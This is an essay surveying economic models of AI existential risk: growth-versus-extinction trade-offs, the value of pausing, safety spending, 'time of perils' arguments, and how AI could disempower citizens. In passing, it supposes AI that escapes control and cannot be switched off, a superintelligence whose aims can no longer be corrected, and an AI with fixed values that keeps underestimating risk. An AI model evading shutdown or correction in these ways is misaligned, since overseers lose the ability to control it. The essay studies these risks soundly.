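In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion than Jones. They think a real boom requires AI to take over the main decisions, so their planner chooses between growth of 1.75 percent a year with people in charge and 5 to 40 percent after AI takes over. Suppose the boom brings 30 percent growth, the discount rate is 3 percent, and a misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept up to a 45 percent chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 percent. (They write 0.0028 percent in the text, but the table behind it gives a probability of 0.0028.) With risk aversion of 2, the limit is about one in 90,000.

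In another scenario, the AI serves people well at first and causes their extinction later. Because the planner discounts the future, even certain extinction can be acceptable if it is far enough away. With risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would choose the boom if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. With logarithmic utility, 42 years would be enough. If the yearly risk of extinction instead rises with consumption towards some maximum, the planner with risk aversion of 1.5 would choose the boom only if that maximum is below 0.009 percent.

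Much of the disagreement with Jones comes from the value placed on life. Jones sets utility so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence minimum, and the results in their tables follow if today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. People so far above subsistence gain almost nothing from further growth. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year of their lives is worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $17 million at Jones's figure for average consumption. If the same planner valued a year of life at six years of consumption, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. The stricter result therefore depends on valuing life far more than American regulators do, and doesn't follow from ordinary risk aversion alone.

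Growiec and Prettner also urge caution because the coefficient of risk aversion comes from studies of how individuals save and take risks with money. Nobody knows whether it describes how willing humanity is, or should be, to risk extinction.

### The option of waiting

In Jones's simpler model, the economy stops growing when the AI is off, which overstates the benefit of using it. Houlden's extension of the model, written for the effective altruism movement, lets ordinary growth of 2 percent continue instead. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent AI growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, this shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15 and lowers the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent. In another case, it becomes best not to use the AI at all. Including ordinary growth matters less if AI growth is very fast, since 2 percent is then a poor substitute.

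Houlden also lets the planner wait while AI becomes safer. Suppose AI would bring 30 percent growth, and a six-month pause would cut its yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of Houlden's cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays the growth. The pause is worthwhile if extra consumption stays valuable as people get richer and either the planner discounts the future little or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while typical losses are around 0.4 percent.

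Houlden's original post understates the case for waiting when the planner can choose the length of the pause. Its results seemed to show that pausing was rarely worthwhile, although a pause of 5 or even 13 years was best in some cases. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had led the program to select pause lengths that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. The corrected version finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed. However, Houlden assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage in each year of the pause, and accepts that waiting without investing in safety would be unlikely to achieve this.

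### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes AI will be developed and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. Jones compares the risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly by limiting their own economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

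The main example assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent in ten years. Safety work can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In the March 2025 version, Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in a third of them, usually because the risk is very small or because money does little to reduce it. These figures count only the welfare of people already alive. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best amount in the main example rises to 29.5 percent.

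But the 15.8 percent does not fit Jones's own value of life. At today's GDP of about $85,000 per person, spending that share for ten years would cost each person about $134,000, while reducing the risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to count the cost of one year of spending but the benefit of ten. If the cost counts in every year, the first dollar spent on safety is worth about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend in this example is zero.

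Safety spending can still be worthwhile. Under the same assumptions about effectiveness, the first dollar would pay for itself if the risk were about 2.5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Anyone who accepts those estimates has good reason to spend a lot on safety, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent would need to believe that spending is more effective than Jones assumes to justify it.

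### Adopting AI while learning whether it is dangerous

These calculations treat the size of the danger as known. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) instead lets people learn about it over time. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as widespread disinformation or cyberattacks that disrupt production. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

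The planner adopts the new technology in a sector when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss. The expected loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how much damage it would do in that sector, and how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology afterwards. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming. In the main example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that a disaster is still to come has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds others later.

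Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth from a new technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly when the potential damage is large. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. In their model, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement also makes the possible harm grow faster. A short delay also loses relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, however, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

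The model can't describe a growth boom, because its calculations only make sense if the economy grows more slowly than the rate at which the planner discounts the future, which is 4 percent in the example. It also treats years without a disaster as evidence about future risk. Twenty such years would be good evidence about an AI that stayed much the same, but weak evidence about a far more capable system released in the twenty-first year. Finally, the model assumes that the planner learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can discover its dangers only by using it, there is a case for trying it early in a few sectors.

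Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt AI too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A separate tax on the use of AI in each sector could correct this, but a regulator would have to know how much harm AI might do in each. A simpler measure is to ban AI from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Such rules can discourage innovation if companies can't predict them. Gans (2024) cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

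### The hazard rate and the planner

In the 2023 working-paper version of *The AI Dilemma*, Jones describes the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up". This is not a serious fault, because Jones uses them to illustrate the trade-off. A more serious problem is that the risk stays the same for as long as the AI runs. An AI that had driven 40 years of rapid growth would presumably be far more capable than it was at the start, and probably more dangerous if something went wrong.

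Jones's rule still works when the risk rises over time, because the planner only has to compare *v* with *g*/δ at each moment. Suppose growth is 10 percent, utility is logarithmic, and the yearly risk starts at 0.5 percent. If the risk stays at that level, the planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction. If the risk doubles every five years, the planner stops after less than eight years, with a total risk of about 7 percent. In the second case, people could have the early part of a boom at fairly low risk, provided they noticed the danger rising and were able to stop.

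The ability to stop the AI matters a great deal in Jones's model. If an AI carries a constant 1 percent yearly risk of extinction and raises growth from 2 percent to 10 percent while it runs, a planner with logarithmic utility and a 2 percent discount rate would run it for about ten years. The same planner would never start it if nobody could switch it off afterward. Real AI might be hard to switch off because it had escaped control, or because too much of the economy depended on it. The model assumes that people keep their 55-fold gain in consumption after they turn the AI off, but an economy that AI had run for 40 years would probably shrink drastically without it. The model also assumes that there is no extinction risk without AI, and an economist who thinks stagnation is itself dangerous may give the opposite advice.

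Extinction is the only catastrophe in Jones's calculation. If AI left everyone alive and rich but powerless, the planner would count this as a complete success. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, objects that models based only on consumption, utility or survival leave out much of what makes a life good, including health, relationships and control over one's own affairs. One could add these to the utility function, but the value of a future with AI would then depend on who governed it, and none of these models describes that.

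Jones sets aside the question of how anyone would shut AI down, and a blog post on Jones's model calls collective choice "a big if". In practice, a few company heads and political leaders may make the decision. Jones says in the Stanford article that entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner suspect the same of political leaders, and add that competition may push even reluctant leaders to take the risk. In their example, a decision-maker with logarithmic utility would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction, while one with risk aversion of 1.5 would refuse anything above 0.28 percent.

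Even leaders with ordinary attitudes to risk could make the wrong choice if each decided separately. Suppose ten countries can each raise their own growth to 10 percent by running AI, and each that does adds 0.2 percentage points to the world's yearly risk of extinction. If all ten run it, the total is 2 percent, so a planner for the whole world would forbid it. But each country counts only the 0.2 points it adds itself, so its ratio of *g* to δ is 50, far above 6, and it goes ahead. The world could follow Jones's rule only if some authority could stop all ten.

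## The view that faster growth lowers the total risk

Jones's planner can always return to safety by switching the AI off. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, think the world has no safe state to return to. Nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to engineer pathogens would remain dangerous even if technology stopped advancing tomorrow, so the world would run the same risks every year until one of them led to catastrophe. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster progress makes people richer and also lowers the total risk.

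Aschenbrenner began this work as a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and posted a draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, online as leopold (2019). Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Trammell, who had supervised the project, later joined as co-author, and the two replaced the original model with a simpler one. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the derivations for the simpler model.

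### Less time at each dangerous level

In the simplest version, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, *A*. If technology advances by *s* units a year, each unit takes 1/*s* years, so one can add up the cumulative risk *H* over levels of technology instead of over time:

*H* = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ (δ(*A*) / *s*(*A*)) d*A*

The speed *s* appears only in the denominator, so if technology moves through a range of levels twice as fast, the risk from that range halves, however dangerous those levels are.

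Suppose the world must pass through ten years with a 0.5 percent yearly hazard and ten years with a 2 percent hazard before it becomes safe. The yearly hazards add up to 0.25, which gives a 22 percent chance of catastrophe. If growth is twice as fast, each stage takes five years, and the chance falls to 12 percent. People in the sixth year of the faster path would face a hazard of 2 percent instead of 0.5 percent, and might well conclude that speeding up was a mistake.

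If the hazard never falls far enough for the total to be finite, catastrophe is certain with or without acceleration, except that a permanent acceleration sometimes makes the total finite. Otherwise, acceleration can't change the chance of surviving indefinitely, which is already zero. It can still bring catastrophe closer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in their slides (January 2025) that someone who cares mainly about the near future may have reason to slow technology down. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain because it keeps the hazard at its present level. Even a return to the technology of 1924 would only make people live through the nuclear standoffs again.

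A temporary boom that ends in a bust, by contrast, puts the world at a higher level of technology for a while without moving it further along the path, so it adds risk if the higher level is more dangerous.

In this model, faster growth lowers the total risk however high the peak ahead is, because everyone who keeps advancing must cross the peak at some point, and crossing quickly helps more when the peak is higher. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that the argument fails if the peak is high enough. That would be true if the peak's height depended on how fast people arrived or on what they had done to prepare.

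### When safety measures keep their own timetable

The result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is technology multiplied by a second factor, 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time in years. This falling factor could represent policies and tools that improve with time, whatever happens to the rest of technology. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, the hazard is (1 + *t*)^(*k*−2), and its sum over all future time is finite only if *k* is below 1.

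If *k* is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. Acceleration that raises *k* to 1.5 makes cumulative risk infinite and reduces the chance of survival to zero. The safest choice in this example is for technology never to advance, which gives a cumulative risk of 1 and a 37 percent chance of survival.

Some processes might not speed up with economic growth. Treaties take years to negotiate, and courts and regulators learn from cases that arrive one at a time. If an AI boom made software ten times better while these processes continued at their old pace, the situation would be closer to the counterexample than to the case the theorem covers, although Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't draw this conclusion about AI.

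They do accept that choosing which technologies to speed up may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research, for example by supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues that if transformative AI could arrive soon, several years in which protective technologies advanced ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable. A few years matter much more if most of the danger falls in one decade than if it is spread over centuries.

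### Why a richer society might become safer

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it could fall because safety is a luxury, which people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. Economists use the term "Kuznets curve" for something that gets worse as a country develops and then improves, as air pollution often has. A poor country accepts smoke in exchange for factories, then pays to clean it up once it is richer. Existential risk might follow the same pattern.

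In the second model, technology *A* sets the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a share *x* of it and gives up the rest for safety, whether by spending money or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is:

δ = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

In the paper's main example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. So if technology doubles and people consume as much as before, the hazard halves. The hazard falls in this case only because β is larger than α. Otherwise, a society that spent all its new wealth on safety could not make itself safer.

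At first people are poor and the planner gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises with technology. As in Jones's models, survival becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption as people get richer. After a certain date, the planner therefore starts giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. A planner who expects faster growth later will also be more careful now, because there is more to lose.

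The example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The yearly hazard is about 0.1 percent today, peaks at just under 0.2 percent around 2049, and then declines. The chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent. A sudden leap that advanced technology by ten years would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

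By the paper's formulas, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Over nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, spread over centuries. Permanently faster growth would therefore reduce the total risk far more than a ten-year leap. If technology grew by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the chance of survival would be at least 92 percent under the same formulas.

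A growth boom looks very attractive on these numbers, but they depend on a government with extraordinary power. Two hundred years after the peak in the slow-growth example, the planner is giving up more than 90 percent of potential consumption, though people are still over four times as rich as they were at the peak. Whoever makes that choice must be able to enforce it everywhere, for centuries, against anyone who would rather consume more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technologies, since one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that it brings severe regulation sooner. Some readers have taken a simpler message from the paper. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, discusses it and concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all".

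The curve also depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which strongly affects the results of Jones's models too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5. If the coefficient is above 1, the value of the future approaches a ceiling while the benefit of further consumption keeps shrinking, so the planner tolerates less and less danger, and survival is possible. If it is exactly 1, the case of logarithmic utility, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow for the total to stay finite, so catastrophe is certain. If it is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Faster growth can then shorten humanity's life expectancy, because a society that stayed at a low and fairly safe level of technology might last longer than one that moved quickly to a more dangerous level.

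### State risk and transition risk

Everything so far concerns state risk, which comes from remaining at a given level of technology, rather than transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. A stockpile of nuclear weapons carries state risk because a war could start in any year the stockpile exists. Testing a new weapon that might set fire to the atmosphere carries transition risk, and delaying the same test by ten years doesn't make it safer.

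The 18 percent risk from twenty years at 1 percent a year falls to 9.5 percent if people get through the same period in ten years. Twenty experiments with a 1 percent risk each also give a total of 18 percent, whether they take twenty years or two. If haste makes people careless and raises the risk of each experiment to 3 percent, the total is about 46 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk as a hazard rate that rises with the speed of progress, *s*, in proportion to *s*^ζ. Since each unit of progress takes 1/*s* years, the risk per unit is proportional to *s*^(ζ−1). Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. If doubling the speed triples the risk of each experiment, ζ is about 2.6.

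Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that the safest speed may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk (December 2025 version, quoted in the business blog 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). For example, suppose the world must take twenty steps to reach safety, and each year of waiting carries a 1 percent hazard. At one step a year, each step adds a risk of 0.25 percent, and the risk per step rises in proportion to speed.

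| Steps per year | Years needed | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 35% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 41% |

In this hypothetical example, the best speed is two steps a year, so a world moving at one step a year should speed up, and one moving at ten should slow down a lot. The general result that the best speed is positive isn't enough to determine whether actual growth is too slow or too fast.

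Taking the steps towards safe AI faster reduces state risk, the danger that accumulates between steps, but not the danger in the steps themselves. *AI acceleration* overlooks this difference when it argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure. If state risk were zero, the safest course would be to stop completely, since nobody would then take the later steps.

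A planner can also respond to transition risk by spending more on safety, which has a large effect in the model. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ is the coefficient of risk aversion. With the values in the main example, the limit is 5. An acceleration that would triple the risk of each experiment without this response would instead reduce the total risk by over a quarter. But the planner would have to cut everyone's consumption by about half for as long as the acceleration lasted, and it is hard to imagine a government doing that during a boom.

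Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the advantage of running experiments at the same time. It assumes that one safety measure can cover all of them, the way monitoring sewage protects people against new diseases from any laboratory. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Much AI testing seems more like that equipment than like sewage monitoring. A company that releases four models a year instead of two needs about twice as many testers, or each model gets less attention.

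### The kind of risk at each level of capability

The slides give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk, alongside work in a frontier virology laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't sort AI systems any further by the kind of danger they pose. But if their distinction is extended to levels of AI capability, the case for faster growth is much stronger at some levels than at others.

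Much of the danger from today's AI agents is state risk. A very damaging attack may happen in any year when criminals can rent systems that find security flaws faster than hospitals and power companies fix them. Faster progress would shorten this period if it also got the flaws fixed sooner. But Kapoor and colleagues emphasise that organisations are slow to adopt new defences. If attackers adopt new models within days while hospitals take years, faster progress could leave hospitals further behind.

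Human-level AI would bring both ongoing risks and risks from single steps. An economy that ran on millions of AI workers would face some risk every day that a group of them might go wrong or that someone might use them to seize power. Getting through that period quickly would be worthwhile if a safer one followed. Other risks would come from particular steps, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human review or giving them control of weapons. Rushing those decisions would save little time and leave less time to check them.

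The risk from creating superintelligence seems to be mostly transition risk. If the first system had aims that people could no longer correct, the outcome might be settled within days, and it would hardly matter whether the system arrived in 2030 or 2040, except for what people learned in between. The theorem about time spent at dangerous levels is therefore not a reason to create superintelligence sooner. Any reason to hurry has to come from the other dangers people face while they wait.

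The risk added by waiting may be small. In a 2020 discussion under Aschenbrenner's post, Trammell supposed for the sake of argument that the current hazard was 1 percent a century and guessed that most of it came from existing dangers, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. At that rate, a ten-year delay adds a risk of 0.1 percent. If ten more years of preparation cut the one-time risk from superintelligence from 10 percent to 9 percent, the delay would remove ten times as much risk as it added. The main example in the 2024 paper assumes a hazard ten times higher, about 0.1 percent a year, and there the same delay would add roughly as much risk as it removed. So the argument for speed depends on the present level of state risk and on how much preparation a year of delay would allow, and nobody knows either well.

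The benefits of wealth also take time to arrive. A commenter on the same post, riceissa, noted that the graphs in the original paper covered hundreds of years and that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction during the first hundred. Another commenter, Alex HT, defended the model but conceded that if AI comes within the next 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits never materialise. The Kuznets curve could still help if a boom made people rich and cautious before anyone could build superintelligence. Otherwise, humanity would face its most dangerous step while the risk was near its peak or still rising.

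### Is there good reason to expect safety later?

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people have mostly asserted the existence of a time of perils without a strong defence. Harris's *Summary* (2023) describes his paper *High risk, low reward*, which challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If the risk is 20 percent in every century forever, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add just one more. Anyone who thinks that the danger is high and that a small reduction now is worth trillions of future lives must therefore believe that the danger will later fall almost to nothing, as the time of perils view holds.

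Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the claim has received surprisingly little defence given its importance, and they offer their model partly to fill that gap. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of the model, in which risk depended on the amount of goods produced. In later versions, risk depends on technology instead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in a footnote that they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism, but they don't address it point by point.

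The new model shows how a time of perils could arise from ordinary motives, without relying on many guesses about future inventions, but it is much weaker evidence that one has arisen. Its result depends heavily on the assumption that β exceeds α, which means that a society can become safe by spending enough on safety. The main argument for this assumption is that catastrophe would otherwise be unavoidable at any speed of growth. That may be a sensible reason to act as if the assumption were true, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true. People who care about the next few generations, and not only about surviving forever, can't ignore the possibility that it is false.

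### Rivalry between states

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, raised probably the most damaging objection. In a comment that another reader quoted under Aschenbrenner's post, he said that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world, which "is assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that decided this way would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, and after the first SARS outbreak it would have prepared well enough to stop Covid-19. Real states build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they may keep doing so however rich they become. If states could cooperate, they could already have both very low risk and high consumption.

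In 2019 Trammell suggested extending the model to compare the effect of faster growth with that of better cooperation between countries. In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if policy is bad enough, acceleration may do less good or even raise the total risk. They also cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument, in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, that governments do far too little about catastrophes, even judged only by the interests of people alive today. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the burden of proof on advocates of slowing down, arguing that a slowdown reduces total risk only if the failure of policy is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

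Their reply holds for one kind of failure. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, each of which controls a tenth of the hazard and counts only the harm to its own people. With the values in the main example, the hazard then peaks about 80 years later and about five times as high, and the chance of survival drops from 65 percent to roughly 10 percent. But the hazard still falls eventually, because each country cares more about safety as it gets richer, so faster growth still lowers the total risk.

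When countries are rivals, nothing in the model ensures that the hazard ever falls. A country that gives up output for safety loses some consumption, and it may also risk defeat by a rival that doesn't make the same sacrifice. Getting richer doesn't make that risk easier to bear, because the rival is getting richer too and can afford more dangerous weapons. AI developers may be in a similar position. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk depends on technical considerations and also on market structure, resource constraints and the institutions that shape how competitors divide their effort between speed and safety.

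Growiec and Prettner also think a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve, and they add a danger specific to AI. People might fix the values of a powerful AI before they notice that growth is making extinction more likely. The AI could then keep underestimating the risk. Growing wealth would not lead to more spending on safety, because the people who had become rich enough to want it would no longer be making the decision.

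## The view that the growth boom could itself end democratic government

People could also lose the power to make such decisions even if AI fully obeyed its owners. Several economists and AI researchers warn that this kind of catastrophe could come at or before human-level AI. They all assume that rulers and owners have treated ordinary people fairly well largely because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines can do the work and the fighting, and taxes on machines can fund the government, that reason disappears, and the boom would give a few people enough wealth to do without everyone else.

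*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues from history that states that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers built public schools and extended political rights, and that even dictators have needed police officers willing to obey them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), explains that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes.

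Oil states are the closest existing comparison. A government funded by oil has little need for its citizens' taxes or skills, and many such governments neglect their people, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI will have the same effect on states and companies everywhere if nobody acts to prevent it. Oil states only partly support this argument. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, shares the proceeds widely, and Oman has used its oil money to expand public services, while in Equatorial Guinea a small circle around the president has kept most of the wealth. A government that doesn't need its people may still look after them, but it can choose not to. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

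### Concentration, broken institutions and falling skills

Carvalho explores a worst case, calls it a tail risk, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and freedom. Three "amplifiers" could make AI's effects much larger than those of earlier automation.

One danger is economic concentration. Rich countries have welfare states that they can neither afford nor dismantle, so their governments badly want growth, and the American government also fears falling behind China. Carvalho expects it to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and protect them from thieves and competitors. With government backing, these companies could borrow cheaply and buy up power stations, chip makers and firms that use AI. A firm that stayed independent could still lose its profits, because its AI supplier could raise the price once the firm had dismissed its accountants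 and rebuilt its work around the system. The supplier could also cut off a company or a whole country, which would stop work there much as a strike would.

This route to power requires a small number of suppliers. If anyone could run human-level AI cheaply, nobody could threaten to withhold it. Carvalho thought such wide access had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, open model in January 2025. But profits and influence might then go to whoever sold the most popular applications, as they went to Google and Amazon after the internet became cheap.

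The second amplifier, the breaking of democratic institutions, could happen even in a competitive market. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it needs workers to build the cars and customers to buy them, and the government taxes the wages, sales and profits. With good enough AI, the family could instead make robots to build its houses, grow its food and teach its children. It would no longer need workers or customers, and the government would have no sales to tax. Even a feudal lord depended on a steward, a blacksmith and peasants. Owners in this position would have no material reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

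Protest would also be a weaker threat. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest.

The third amplifier is a fall in people's own abilities. In 2023 Google DeepMind's coding program went from the level of the median competitor to beating 85 percent of competitors. Students who read about this may decide not to learn to code. If many do, the next generation of programmers will be weaker, and the same program might beat 95 percent of them without any improvement, which would give firms more reason to use it. Skills also carry over from one task to another, and young people learn working habits from adults with jobs, so the decline could spread, and AI would reach the human level partly because people had become less capable.

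Carvalho acknowledges that Go is a counterexample. After AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players studied Go programs' moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 one player beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. But people play Go for pleasure, while most students learn accounting because they expect to be paid to do it.

### Why the boom might never come

Carvalho claims that without countermeasures there may be no growth take-off at all, and that GDP could shrink dramatically. Part of the drop would come from how GDP is measured. When the family stops selling cars and makes robots for its own estate, the car sales disappear from GDP and little replaces them, even though production on the estate is booming and the family lives better than before.

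A real fall in production is harder to explain. A collapse in people's skills reduces output only if essential tasks still depend on those skills, because output can keep rising if machines can do all those tasks. The second amplifier requires machines that can replace nearly everyone, so it doesn't combine easily with a collapse in production. Carvalho's case for a failed boom is strongest for AI that discourages people from learning but can't fully replace them.

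### How the economy, culture and the state could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that requires no plot or sudden leap in AI's abilities. American consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of its income. Companies therefore make money mainly by hiring people to produce what other people want. If AI does the work, the income goes elsewhere, and companies shift production toward what its new recipients want.

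Culture has also depended on people. An idea could spread only if people repeated it, so an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to die with them. AI systems can now write stories, give advice and pass ideas to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

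The state depends on people to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police who may refuse an order, and to work as officials and judges who decide how to apply the law. AI could take over each of these roles. Governments would have good reasons to let it, including lower costs, less corruption and fear of better-armed rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state corrects an economy that no longer serves people, the correction can make the state depend less on its citizens. The steps of the following loop come from their paper, and the numbers are only illustrative.

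Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, workers receive 60, and the government taxes all income at 30 percent. The government raises 30, of which 18 comes from wages, and workers keep 42. AI then triples output to 300, but workers' share falls to a tenth, or 30. The government now raises 90, of which only 9 comes from wages. It pays half of the 90 to workers, who end up with 66 after tax, more than they had before. But more than two-thirds of their income now comes from the government, which gets nine-tenths of its revenue from the owners of machines.

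Those owners then ask for looser limits on replacing people with AI, including in government offices. They pay for lobbying and for media campaigns that make the change seem natural. The government agrees because its revenue rises with their profits. More people lose their jobs, wages fall further, and people need larger payments from a government that depends on them even less. The cycle then repeats, and elections can continue throughout.

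Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay prosperous but no longer have much say in what the economy produces or the government does. In "absolute disempowerment", they can't secure even the basics, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two such gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues' account, and criticises them for the mechanisms they leave out. The loop above has at least one weak step, because it doesn't explain why voters would allow it to continue. Retired people already depend on the state, pay little tax on wages and can't go on strike, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Carvalho makes the same point about Social Security, the American pension system. Votes can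 protect people whose work nobody needs, but only while officials count them honestly and soldiers accept the result. The argument that the boom could end democratic government therefore becomes much stronger once machines hold those jobs as well.

### Networkers, caretakers and the corporate pyramid

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) thinks AI could endanger democracy by taking over middle-class office jobs. During the Covid-19 pandemic, "networkers" could work from home because they handled information, while "caretakers" had to go out to work with people and things in a particular place. Networkers receive text, data and images, apply what they know, and send out more. AI can learn to do this from enough examples of experts at work.

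Motors replaced muscles, while the telegraph and telephone made human brains more useful over long distances. Large organisations came to employ many educated people, and Myerson suggests that this growing middle class may have helped democracy spread. If AI replaces these workers, organisations could become larger while fewer people direct them.

Drago and Laine describe how this might happen inside a company, through a process they call "pyramid replacement". They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. Most firms first stop hiring juniors, which avoids the trouble of firing anyone. Better systems then replace the existing junior staff, followed by managers, until only the top executives remain. In a few firms, the board might replace the executives too. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and cautious managers could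 slow the process, and that some senior jobs depend on personal relationships that AI may not replace.

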